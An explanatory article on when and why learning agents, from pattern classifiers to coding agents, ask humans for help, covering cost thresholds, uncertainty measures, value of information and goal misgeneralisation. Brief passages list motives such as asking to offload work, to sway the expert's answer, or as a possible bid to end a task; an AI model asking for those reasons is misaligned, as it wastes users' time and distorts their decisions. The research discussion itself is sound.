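# Why learning agents ask for help, and how to tell their motives apart

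## What selective asking is, and why its motive is hard to read

Selective asking means choosing whether to request help based on the situation. A learning agent, which is any person, animal or program that makes better decisions through experience, settles some cases alone and takes others to an expert. The expert is whoever answers, usually a person and sometimes another system. Engineers have worked on this choice since at least 1970, at first for machines that sort patterns into categories, later for programs that learn from rewards, and now for language models that write software and carry out tasks online. Psychologists study the same choice in people and animals.

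Counting an agent's requests is easier than finding out why it makes them, because quite different causes can produce the same request. The agent may be in doubt, asking may have little downside, or training may have rewarded it for asking. The cause matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. More practice on a topic should reduce requests from an agent that asks from doubt, but may have no effect on one that asks because it was rewarded for asking.

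### A coding agent that stops to ask

Claude Code is a product of the AI company Anthropic in which a language model, Claude, reads, writes and runs code for a user. Each turn starts with the user's instruction and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions and compared how often the agent stops to ask with how often the user interrupts. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest ones, and its rate of questions rises faster with complexity than the rate of interruptions. The paper gives the exact rates only in a chart. Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports that on the most complex goals the agent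 asks a question in 16.4% of turns and the user interrupts in 7.1%.

Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". It adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before changing anything, might affect the numbers.

The company also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping. It found that 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to get missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Some of these reasons have little to do with doubt. An agent without a password lacks access however confident it is, and an agent that seeks approval before deleting a database may be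 quite sure that deletion is the right step. The categories also reflect Claude's interpretation of each stop, which is weaker evidence than seeing what would have prevented the stop.

Independent data show different rates, with users interrupting more often than the agent asks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. The researchers call the low rate of agent stops surprising. It is lower than 16.4% partly because that figure covers only the hardest goals. The counting method may also contribute to the gap. The researchers' example of an agent stop is a call to a dedicated question tool, and a count based on that tool would miss questions the agent types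 at the end of its reply. The developers are also early adopters of a new logging tool, so they don't represent users in general.

Asking does vary with the task in both datasets. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. But the writing turns were also longer, averaging 6.3 minutes against 3.5. An agent with a constant chance of asking per minute, whatever the task, would ask about 1.8 times as often in the longer turns. The observed ratio is 2.5, so turn length could account for a good part of the difference, but not all of it.

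The same problem affects the rise in Anthropic's data. A complex task makes the agent less likely to be right, but it also means that a wrong turn would waste more work, and it gives the agent more occasions to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous, and complex tasks may resemble the ones used in that training. How often the agent returns to the person also depends partly on who is in charge. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, Claude took about eight actions per turn where users kept most decisions about execution, and about sixteen where Claude made most of the planning decisions.

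### What an agent can ask for

A query is any request the agent makes to the expert for help. The oldest kind in machine learning is the request for a label, in which the program shows the expert an example, such as a photograph of a skin mole, and asks which category it belongs to. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such an agent can ask for a reward observation, which is a score for what it has just done, or for a demonstrated action, in which the expert shows what to do in the current situation.

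Agents built on language models more often lack a requirement, some fact about the task that the user never stated. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is building a daily sales report and has to find out which time zone defines a business day. Finally, an agent can request a takeover, which hands the decision itself to the expert. When it asks only for a label or a missing requirement, the agent still decides what to do next.

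These differences affect how much of the expert's time a query takes and what it can reveal. Providing a label may take a second, while taking over the task may take an afternoon. Designers also largely decide in advance how often an agent asks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and argue that developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from how capable the agent is. An agent built for a user who approves each step will make frequent requests that may have little to do with its own state.

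### Between always and never

An agent needs no judgement to ask for help every time or to never ask. Neither policy works well when the expert's time is valuable and errors are harmful, because always asking saves the expert no work and never asking leaves every mistake uncorrected.

A benchmark can be built so that an agent scores zero if it always acts or always refuses. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use software tools. One version in each pair is safe to carry out. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that makes carrying it out wrong. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, and acting at random cannot do better than 25%. The best of the seventeen models tested reached 59.5%.

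One test also provides direct evidence against constant asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that estimates the value of an answer before asking a question. In the test, which measured how well assistants satisfy users' preferences, this assistant scored 56–59%, around 6% ahead of a version that always asked. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions scored 44%, though it asked roughly five times as many questions.

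Asking is easy to confuse with abstention, which means declining to answer without getting anything back from an expert. Liu and colleagues count both explicit refusals and requests for clarification as correct restraint, which suits their purpose of finding out whether agents know when to hold back. However, an agent could score high on their benchmark by refusing well rather than asking well. The value of asking, unlike that of abstaining, depends on how good and how quick the expert is.

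### The price of a question

The basic rule for when to ask comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which studied pattern recognisers that could "reject" an input, or decline to classify it. Rejecting more inputs means fewer errors, and Chow described the best rule for making this tradeoff. If somebody then supplies the right category for the rejected inputs, each rejection becomes a query, and the same rule applies.

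The derivation takes two lines. Let *c* be the query cost, what a question takes from the agent's score or from the expert's time, and let *w* be the error cost, what is lost when the agent acts alone and is wrong. Let *p* be the agent's confidence, its own estimate of the chance that it would be right without help. Acting alone costs *w* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*w*. Asking costs *c* for certain. The agent should therefore ask when

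*c* < (1 − *p*)*w*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

The agent asks when its confidence is below the asking threshold, 1 − *c*/*w*. If a question takes one minute and a mistake takes twenty minutes to repair, the threshold is 95%. If the mistake takes only four minutes to repair, the threshold is 75%. The same rule can make an agent ask constantly or never ask. If questions take no time, the threshold is 100% and the agent asks about everything it is not certain of. If a question takes as long as repairing a mistake, the threshold is zero and the agent never asks.

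*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two categories, with the error cost set to 1 and the query cost to 0.2. The machine answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. With only two categories, the better guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the machine never declines if the query cost is above 0.5. The paper also points out that the rule doesn't use the exact probability, so the machine answers "positive" at both 0.88 and 0.96. An observer who sees the machine answer or decline therefore learns only which side of the threshold its confidence fell on.

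The rule assumes that the expert is always right, that a correct action costs nothing, and that the answer is useful only for this decision. It also assumes that the agent is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, so when it is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Under these conditions, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that 1 − *c*/*w* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. They also analyse what happens when the agent is miscalibrated. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points and uses a threshold of 75% will ask only when its true chance is below 65%. It behaves exactly like a calibrated agent with a higher cost of asking.

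### Two agents with the same request

Suppose a company runs two agents that ask for help when their confidence falls below a threshold. One sorts incoming email, where a mistake is as bad as having to ask four questions, so its threshold is 75%. The other issues refunds, where a mistake is as bad as having to ask twenty, so its threshold is 95%. If the sorting agent is 70% confident about a message and the refund agent is 90% confident about a claim, both are five points below their thresholds. Both therefore ask, and the two events look identical in a log. But the sorting agent asks mainly because it is unsure, while the refund agent asks mainly because it has a low tolerance for error.

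The two requests alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The observed behaviour depends on two unknown quantities, confidence and threshold, and many combinations of the two fit it equally well. We can distinguish the cases by changing one quantity at a time.

| Situation | Sorting agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| As found | 70% confident, needs 75%: asks | 90% confident, needs 95%: asks |
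| Same price for both: a mistake costs five questions | 70% confident, needs 80%: asks | 90% confident, needs 80%: acts |
| Same difficulty for both: cases on which each is 85% confident | 85% confident, needs 75%: acts | 85% confident, needs 95%: asks |

Under a common price only the sorting agent still asks. On cases of equal difficulty only the refund agent does.

Anthropic's climbing rate does not settle why the agent asks, because the threshold for asking can rise with task difficulty. A coding agent might be 90% confident on simple and complex tasks alike. If a mistake on a simple task is five times as bad as asking a question, the threshold is 80% and the agent carries on. If a mistake on a complex task is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 95% and the agent stops to ask. It then asks more on harder tasks even though its confidence is the same. Thresholds can also differ between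 agents. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found implicit thresholds from 53% to over 90% among eight language models, largely unrelated to the models' estimates of their own accuracy.

To tell why an agent asked for help, an observer needs to know what other work it had, as well as its confidence and the cost of asking. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent that lacks a requirement can search old records for it or ask a person who is only sometimes available. Two agents face the same costs and the same even chance that the records hold the answer. The agent with nothing else to do searches first and asks only if the search fails. The agent with one other piece of work left asks at once, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer. The probability that the person ends up answering a question is 50% for the first agent and 75% for the second, although both are equally uncertain throughout.

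The wording of an agent's questions is a limited guide to its motive. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out web tasks for simulated users who often left things unsaid. Only 24% of the models' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had omitted. Many of the rest must have had some other cause, although that cause could still be honest doubt, since a model can misread a complete request. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports on sessions in which Claude Code tuned kernels, small programs where speed is critical. Of the 35 structured questions the agent asked the human, 24 included an option to accept the current state or stop. Such a question could be a request for a decision or equally a bid to end the work, and the text would be the same in either case.

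### A working definition of motive

An agent's "motive" for asking here means the factor whose change would alter its asking while everything else stays fixed. This functional definition makes no claim about feelings or consciousness, and it applies to a thermostat-like program as well as to a person. A motive is always relative to a comparison. If the price of the sorting agent's questions rose until its threshold fell to 65%, it too would stop asking, although doubt was its motive in the table's comparison. Saying that an agent asks "from doubt" means that an ordinary level of confidence would have stopped it from asking and an ordinary price would not.

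Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a similar definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They say an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. To apply this test to queries, we can provide the label whether or not the agent asks. If the agent stops asking, it was asking to get the label. If it keeps asking, either it was after something else or its behaviour does not adapt to what asking achieves. Ward and colleagues state that their behavioural test matches an agent's own reasons only when the agent adapts optimally to such changes, which an agent acting from habit does not. The definition used here is wider than theirs because it covers conditions such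 as low confidence or a small penalty for asking, as well as outcomes the agent pursues.

Seven candidates recur in the research:

- Uncertainty is the motive when a rise in the agent's confidence would stop the questions.
- An agent moved by the value of information asks because the answer could change its decision, and it stays silent, however unsure, if every possible answer would lead to the same action.
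- Low cost is at work when the agent asks because a question takes little from its score or from the expert, and a higher price would put it off.
- A trained habit makes the agent ask in situations that resemble those where asking earned reward, even if the answer is of no use.
- Offloading means asking in order to be spared the work, so that the questions end once asking saves no effort.
- In deference the agent leaves a decision to a person, either because it is uncertain what the person wants or because it follows a fixed rule.
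- Influence on the expert is the motive when the agent asks so as to obtain an answer it already favours, and would not bother if its question could not sway the reply.

An agent can have more than one of these motives at once. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to friends and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep the money if any one of these were the only benefit. All three still count as reasons. The opposite case, in which each reason is enough by itself, is harder to test. Suppose an agent is unsure whether a file is safe to delete and also follows a standing rule to ask before any deletion. If an experimenter raises the agent's confidence, it still asks because of the rule, and if the experimenter removes only the rule, it still asks because it is unsure. Only an experiment that changes both together would show that each had been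 sufficient.

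## Uncertainty: what the agent does not know

The simplest account of asking is that agents ask, or ought to ask, about whatever they are least sure of. The idea comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples an expert labels. An active learner asks in order to do better on later cases, whereas Chow's pattern recogniser declined a case to avoid an error on that case. The active learner mainly needs to rank possible questions, and the ranking depends on how it measures its own uncertainty.

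### Five measures on three photographs

Suppose a program sorts photographs of birds into sparrows, finches and wrens. It has two models that fit the labels seen so far equally well, and it averages their predictions to make its own. The table gives the probabilities of sparrow, finch and wren, in that order, and five measures of uncertainty.

| | Photo A | Photo B | Photo C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50%, 40%, 10% | 90%, 0%, 10% | 48%, 47%, 5% |
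| Second model | 50%, 40%, 10% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 48%, 47%, 5% |
| Average | 50%, 40%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 48%, 47%, 5% |
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Margin | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Entropy | 1.36 bits | 1.36 bits | 1.24 bits |
| Committee disagreement | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.67 bits | 0 bits |

Least confidence is one minus the probability of the most likely label. Margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, so a small margin means more uncertainty. Entropy takes the probability *p* of every label into account. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is zero when one label is certain and one bit for a fair coin. Committee disagreement is the entropy of the vote shares when each model votes for its most likely label.

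Expected information gain measures how far an answer should narrow down which model is right. In Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, the rule of asking where this gain is largest has the name BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. The formula is

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the models' predictions.

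For photo B this is 1.36 − (0.47 + 0.92)/2 = 0.67 bits. The subtracted term is the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if the program knew which model was right. The program can calculate the gain entirely from the models' predictions of the label, because the information a label gives about the models equals the information the models give about the label. This is faster than updating the models for every possible answer to every candidate question.

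Least confidence and margin rank photo C highest, while entropy ranks A and B equally, above C. Only the last two measures separate A from B. On photo A, the models agree that the bird is hard to identify, so no label could favour one model over the other. Voting can exaggerate small differences between models. If one model gives a sparrow 51% and the other gives it 49%, with a finch as the only alternative, the vote splits and the measured disagreement is a full bit, although the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits.

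### A label decided by a coin

The difference between entropy and information gain matters most when some answers are random. Suppose an agent can ask two questions. The answer to the first is a new toss of a fair coin each time, but the agent starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The second has a fixed answer, which the agent is 90% sure it knows.

| Tosses seen, half of them heads | Entropy of the next toss | Information gain from it |
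|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 20 | 1 bit | 0.032 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |

The fixed question has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and its information gain is also 0.47 bits because one answer settles it. An agent that ranks questions by entropy keeps asking about the coin, since each toss leaves the next about as unpredictable as before. Unless there is a very unlikely run of heads or tails, it never asks the fixed question. An agent that ranks by information gain asks the fixed question first. It may then ask about the coin for a while to learn its bias, but the information gain keeps shrinking, so with any constant cost per query the agent eventually stops asking.

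Researchers call uncertainty that more data would remove *epistemic* and randomness that would remain *aleatoric*. The usual formula measures total uncertainty as entropy and splits it into information gain (the epistemic part) and the average entropy of the individual models (the aleatoric part).

Houlsby and colleagues tested the difference on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two categories. Unlike BALD, entropy and committee voting did poorly there. But on many of their real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, which they take as a sign that those datasets contain little noise.

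Recent results conflict on how much it helps to separate reducible uncertainty from the rest. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used images for which the reducible uncertainty could be computed exactly. Asking by that quantity raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as asking by entropy did, and reached the same mid-range performance with 47.8% fewer labels. But *probly* (2026) found that for methods that have to estimate the two parts, total uncertainty was consistently a better guide to asking than the reducible part, possibly because noise is high near category boundaries, where labels are also useful. A third comparison, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), got its best results from disagreement about which label to predict, not from a broader measure.

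These findings are consistent with each other if separating ignorance from noise is valuable but hard to do accurately. That difficulty makes it harder to infer an agent's motive from its behaviour, because an agent that keeps asking about noise may be built to reduce its ignorance but be bad at telling the two apart.

### Reducible by which data?

Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the agent can ask for. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with another coin example. All the training examples come from one region, where each label is a fair coin toss. In a second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, and the agent has to predict a label there. Its uncertainty is one bit, all of it epistemic, because knowing the hidden bit would leave no doubt about the label. More labels from the first region would not reduce this uncertainty,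 but one label from the second would remove it.

An agent that can ask only about the first region is therefore as unsure as it could be but has nothing worth asking, so its silence would not show confidence. Agreement within a committee of models does not prove knowledge either. Young shows that models trained on the same data can all converge on a 50% prediction, so that their disagreement falls to zero while the uncertainty remains.

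Noise can also become reducible if the agent gets a different kind of data. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labels when reducible uncertainty dominates, and measuring more about each case when irreducible uncertainty does. If a photograph is too blurred to identify the bird, labels for similar photographs won't help much, but a second photograph of the same bird might.

### Uncertainty about what the user wants

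A robot told to put the cup on the shelf may see two cups. It can know exactly where both are and how to lift them but not which one the user meant. Practice with more cups would not help, and the answer is not random, because the user already knows it. The robot can resolve this uncertainty only by asking the right person or finding other evidence of what that person wants.

The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) distinguishes unclear instructions from missing skills. It asks a clarifying question when it cannot tell what the user means, and it requests a takeover only when none of the actions it can generate would achieve the task. On a task that involved moving a cup, it needed human intervention at a rate of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a robot that asked whenever its committee of policies disagreed and 0.10 when a person watched and decided when to step in. These rates exclude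 clarifying questions, so the total number of requests may have fallen by less. The comparison still shows the drawback of treating both problems the same way. A committee can disagree because the instruction is vague or because the robot lacks the skill, and when the instruction is vague, a takeover demands more human effort than a clarifying question.

### Asking when the outcome is in doubt

For an agent that acts over many steps, doubt about how the whole task will end often matters more than doubt about a single label. In reinforcement learning, the *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward shrunk by a factor γ for every step it is delayed. Agents commonly learn *Q*, the expected return from a given state and action. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023), the agent also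 learns the variance of the return and asks for help wherever that variance reaches a threshold.

The method resembles the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the value of the next one. The return *R* equals the immediate reward *r* plus γ times the return from the next state, *R′*. Squaring both sides gives

*R*² = *r*² + 2γ*rR′* + γ²*R′*².

Let *M* be the expected value of *R*², and let *Q′* and *M′* be the corresponding quantities for the next state. Then

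*M* = *r*² + 2γ*rQ′* + γ²*M′*, and the variance is *M* − *Q*².

(The paper's printed formula leaves out the *r* in the middle term.) The agent can update *M* after every step, just as it updates *Q*, so it needs no expert during training.

The researchers tested this in simulated grid worlds. In two of them, the agent always knew its position but moved in its chosen direction only 45% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The expert always moved in the direction it chose. On a map with traps, the agent correctly identified four of the five states with the highest variance, and it performed about as well as an agent trained with a penalty for each call that used the same number of expert calls. Training each penalty-trained agent took about 70,000 calls to the expert. On a map with a risky shortcut, the penalty-trained agent did better because it had learned to walk into the shortcut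 and ask for help there. In a third world, where the agent saw only the cells around it and could lose track of its position, the variance rule did better when few expert calls were allowed.

However, return variance reflects chance as well as ignorance. The slips in the first two worlds are random, so an agent that knew everything about the map would still face them. It would keep asking near the traps indefinitely, which is sensible because the expert could prevent the slip. The rule also makes an agent that is almost sure to fail ask no more often than one that is almost sure to succeed. If success is worth 10 and failure 0, the variance is 25 when the chance of success is 50%, and 9 when it is either 90% or 10%.

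*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a successor for self-driving cars, estimates reducible and irreducible uncertainty separately and asks for help when either passes a threshold that adjusts to recent levels. Irreducible uncertainty counts because a junction with a blocked view calls for caution even if the car has seen many like it. Other new systems learn from experience when to ask. The robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) mostly sent alerts where it expected to make little progress alone, and among those situations sent more where it expected help to be useful. *PICA* (2026) trains a robot by rewarding requests that lead to a physical correction and penalising some unnecessary ones. Requests from robots like these may track uncertainty, but they also reflect the expected benefit of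 help or the rewards given in training.

### Asking which answer people prefer

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, asked how many of those choices a model needs. Their algorithm describes each answer by *d* numbers and assumes that people's preferences depend on a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Let *z* be the difference between the descriptions of two answers. The algorithm keeps a matrix Σ, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows by *zz*ᵀ each time the expert compares a pair. It asks about a new pair only if the confidence width,

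√(*z*ᵀΣ⁻¹*z*),

is greater than a threshold Γ. The width is large when the two answers differ in a way that earlier questions have not covered.

With one dimension, a starting value of 1 and pairs that always differ by 1, the width after *n* questions is 1/√(1 + *n*). If Γ is 0.1, the agent asks 99 questions and then stops for good. The expert's answers don't enter this calculation, so the agent would stop after 99 questions even if the expert chose by tossing a coin, whereas an entropy rule would keep it asking.

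In general, the agent asks at most *d*/Γ² questions, up to constants and logarithms. To choose well without asking, it needs a threshold Γ of roughly Δ/√*d*, where Δ is the smallest difference in reward between a best answer and a worse one. This gives a bound of order *d*²/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples the bound. The bound does not depend on the number of prompts, so the agent needs only a limited number of labels however long it runs. The proof requires the weighted-sum assumption and a known value of Δ.

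Neither holds for a real language model, so the version that Ji and colleagues tested replaces the confidence width with the predicted difference in reward between the two answers. It asks when this difference is small, which is the margin rule again. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its query counts rise with the threshold, as they should if the model asks when the difference is below the threshold.) If people like two answers equally, the predicted difference should stay small however much the model learns, and the bound no longer applies.

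The practical version still saved labels, using 32,000 human comparisons where standard training used 62,000. Its average score on six benchmarks was 59.01, against 58.66 for standard training, and it was ahead on three of them and behind on the other three. Much of the benefit came from also training the model on its own guesses for the pairs it did not ask about, rather than from asking good questions. Without those guesses, it scored at most 58.50 and used 38,000 to 43,000 comparisons.

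Newer work tries to bring theory and practice closer together. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty about a neural network's parameters directly, and keep the computation manageable by following only a few directions in which the parameters can vary. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound that adapts to the difficulty of the problem and offers a simpler uncertainty rule for practical use. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the information in a comparison also depends on who makes it if some annotators choose more consistently than others.

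### Wrong without being unsure

All these rules fail when the agent is confidently wrong. Suppose a learner looks for a cut-off on a scale, with negative cases below it and positive cases above. If its first random sample misses a small cluster far from the apparent cut-off, it may become sure of the wrong label for that cluster. It then asks only about cases near the cut-off and never finds the mistake. In one textbook example, such a learner settles on a cut-off with 5% error when one with 2.5% error exists, and asking more questions never corrects it. Language models have a similar problem. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models stated falsehoods with high certainty across many tasks.

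The clearest experiment on this failure uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the risk is greatest when almost no training levels distinguish the two goals.

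Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert, a second agent trained on the new levels, for its next action. They tried five triggers based on the agent's probabilities for its possible actions:

- a low probability for the likeliest action
- a low raw score (logit) for the highest-scoring action
- a low probability for the action it had actually picked
- a low raw score for the action it had picked
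- high entropy over all the actions

The agent did better with each trigger than it did without help, and no trigger was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall and rarely when it met the coin, so it had usually made the mistake before it asked.

The researchers suggest that the agent may have realised at the wall that there was no coin. A simpler explanation is that in training the level ended at the wall, so standing there with the game still running was unfamiliar. The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, which scores how far an observation lies from those seen in training. It worked better with the agent's internal features as input than with the raw image. Even then it only matched an agent that asked at random moments, and random asking clearly beat all five original triggers. Random requests probably did well because they came throughout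 the level, often before the agent had gone wrong.

To find out why the agent did not ask for help at the coin, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs directly on the new levels to decide when to call the expert. The one given the screen called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the original agent's internal features called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and it tended to call near ledges, wherever the coin was. They conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin.

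This evidence is good but indirect. The coin was often on a ledge, so asking near ledges worked very well, and detecting a faint trace of the coin would have improved the second program little, even if the features contained one. A more direct test would be to train a program to predict the coin's position from the features alone. Either way, nothing about the coin made the agent unsure, so no threshold on its uncertainty would have made it ask at the right moment.

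A larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025), suggests that the problem is not specific to CoinRun. It compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 simulated environments. No method was best in more than three of them, and random asking was again surprisingly strong. In 15 of the 19, programs trained on the test levels did better when they could see the environment than when they had only the agent's internal signals. The paper infers that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is useful and easy to extract.

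### Questions with no use for the answer

None of the five measures accounts for what the agent will do with the answer. Houlsby and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a learner often doesn't know in advance which decisions it will face. It is a drawback when the learner does know. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that BALD is a suboptimal guide when the agent cares about particular predictions, and Young proves that the most informative observation can be worthless for the prediction the agent has to make.

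For example, a delivery robot might be 50% sure that a door it will never use is locked, and 90% sure that the customer's entrance is open. Both facts are fixed, so an answer about the unused door would provide 1 bit of information, and one about the entrance 0.47 bits. If the robot asks only because it is uncertain, it will ask about the unused door first and stop asking about it once it has the answer. The sign of this motive is that the agent's questions follow what it could still learn, even when the answer cannot change anything it does.

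## Value of information: whether the answer would change the decision

A robot whose only task is a delivery gains nothing by asking about a door it will never use. In decision theory, an answer's *value of information* is how much better the agent expects to do with the answer than without it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). An agent with this motive asks when the value of information exceeds the query cost.

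### A useless answer and a useful one

Suppose an agent books train journeys and loses 5 points for each question it asks the traveller. It does not know which of two morning trains the traveller took last time, and it considers them equally likely. Both trains run on time, and the traveller has no preference between them. The agent is also unsure which station the traveller needs. It gives the north station a 90% chance and the south station 10%. A booking to the right station is worth 100 points on either train, and a booking to the wrong station is worth nothing.

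| | Which train last time? | Which station? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's beliefs | 50/50 | 90/10 |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Expected payoff without the answer | 100 | 90 |
| Expected payoff with the answer | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the answer | 0 | 10 |
| Value minus the query cost | −5 | 5 |

An agent that asks whenever its entropy is above half a bit will ask only about the train, whereas an agent that weighs the value of an answer against the drawbacks of asking will ask only about the station.

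The table assumes that the traveller's answer is always right. In that case the value of the answer is the *expected value of perfect information*:

E[max *U*(*a*, θ)] − max E[*U*(*a*, θ)].

Here *U*(*a*, θ) is the payoff of action *a* when the true state is θ, E is the average over states according to the agent's beliefs, and max picks the best action. In the left-hand term the agent learns the state before it chooses, and in the right-hand term it chooses without knowing the state. The difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore an answer. It is zero when one action is at least as good as any other in every state.

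Chow's threshold rule is a special case of this formula. If every wrong choice causes the same loss *w*, the value of a perfect answer is (1 − *p*)*w*, which for the station is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The value of asking then depends only on confidence, so an agent that asks because it is uncertain can ask exactly the same questions as one that asks to improve its decisions. An experimenter can tell them apart only by varying the stakes or by including questions whose answers would not change the decision.

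If the expert can be wrong, the answer *x* is only evidence about the state, and the relevant quantity is the *expected value of sample information*:

E[max E[*U*(*a*, θ) | *x*]] − max E[*U*(*a*, θ)].

The outer average is now over the possible answers, and the agent chooses the best action given the answer it hears. An imperfect answer cannot be worth more than a perfect one, so de Neufville's *Information Gathering as a Strategy* uses the value of perfect information as an upper bound on the value of a test.

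The value of an answer can depend heavily on the expert's reliability. Suppose the traveller is in a meeting and a colleague answers the station question instead. If the colleague is right 95% of the time, the answer is worth 5 points, the same as the query cost. If the colleague is right 90% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because hearing "south" only lowers the agent's confidence in the north station from 90% to 50%, which gives it no reason to switch. The answer still provides 0.21 bits of information about the station, so an agent that asks to reduce its uncertainty would have a reason to ask.

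### From one decision to a whole plan

An agent that acts over many steps has a *policy*, a plan that specifies what to do in every state, and one answer can change the policy in many places. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, give a method for estimating what such an answer is worth. They designed it for agents such as robotic vehicles, whose human operator is too busy to volunteer every detail. It works as follows:

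1. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds, each with a probability. A world specifies where every action leads and what every state pays. The agent works out which policy does best on average across these worlds.
2. For each question it could ask, it goes through the possible answers. It updates the probabilities as if it had heard that answer and works out the best policy again.
3. The gain from an answer is the value of the new policy minus the value of the old one, with both valued under the updated probabilities.
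4. The agent averages the gains, giving more weight to the answers it considers more likely.
5. It subtracts the query cost and asks the question with the highest result, provided that result is above zero.

An answer's value is the reward from the new plan minus what the old plan would have earned given that answer. Suppose a robot can take a left corridor, which gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, or a right corridor, which always gives 8. Without help it goes left and expects 10. If the operator says that the left corridor gives 0, the robot goes right and gets 8. The answer gains it 8, because going left would have earned 0. Comparing the 8 with the 10 it expected earlier would wrongly show a loss of 2. If the operator says 20, the robot still goes left and gains nothing from the answer. The expected gain is therefore 4, and the robot should ask if asking reduces its reward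 by less than that.

The method is "myopic" because it ignores later questions. Cohn and colleagues prove that it chooses the best question when the agent can ask only one, has to ask it now and never revises its policy afterwards. They tested it on two small problems, one of which was a grid of nine squares where the agent did not know where its moves would lead. On the grid, the chosen question was worth 0.715 on average, compared with 0.382 for a random question and 0.740 for the best single question in hindsight. The method picked a question about the square on the best route where a wrong step would do the most harm.

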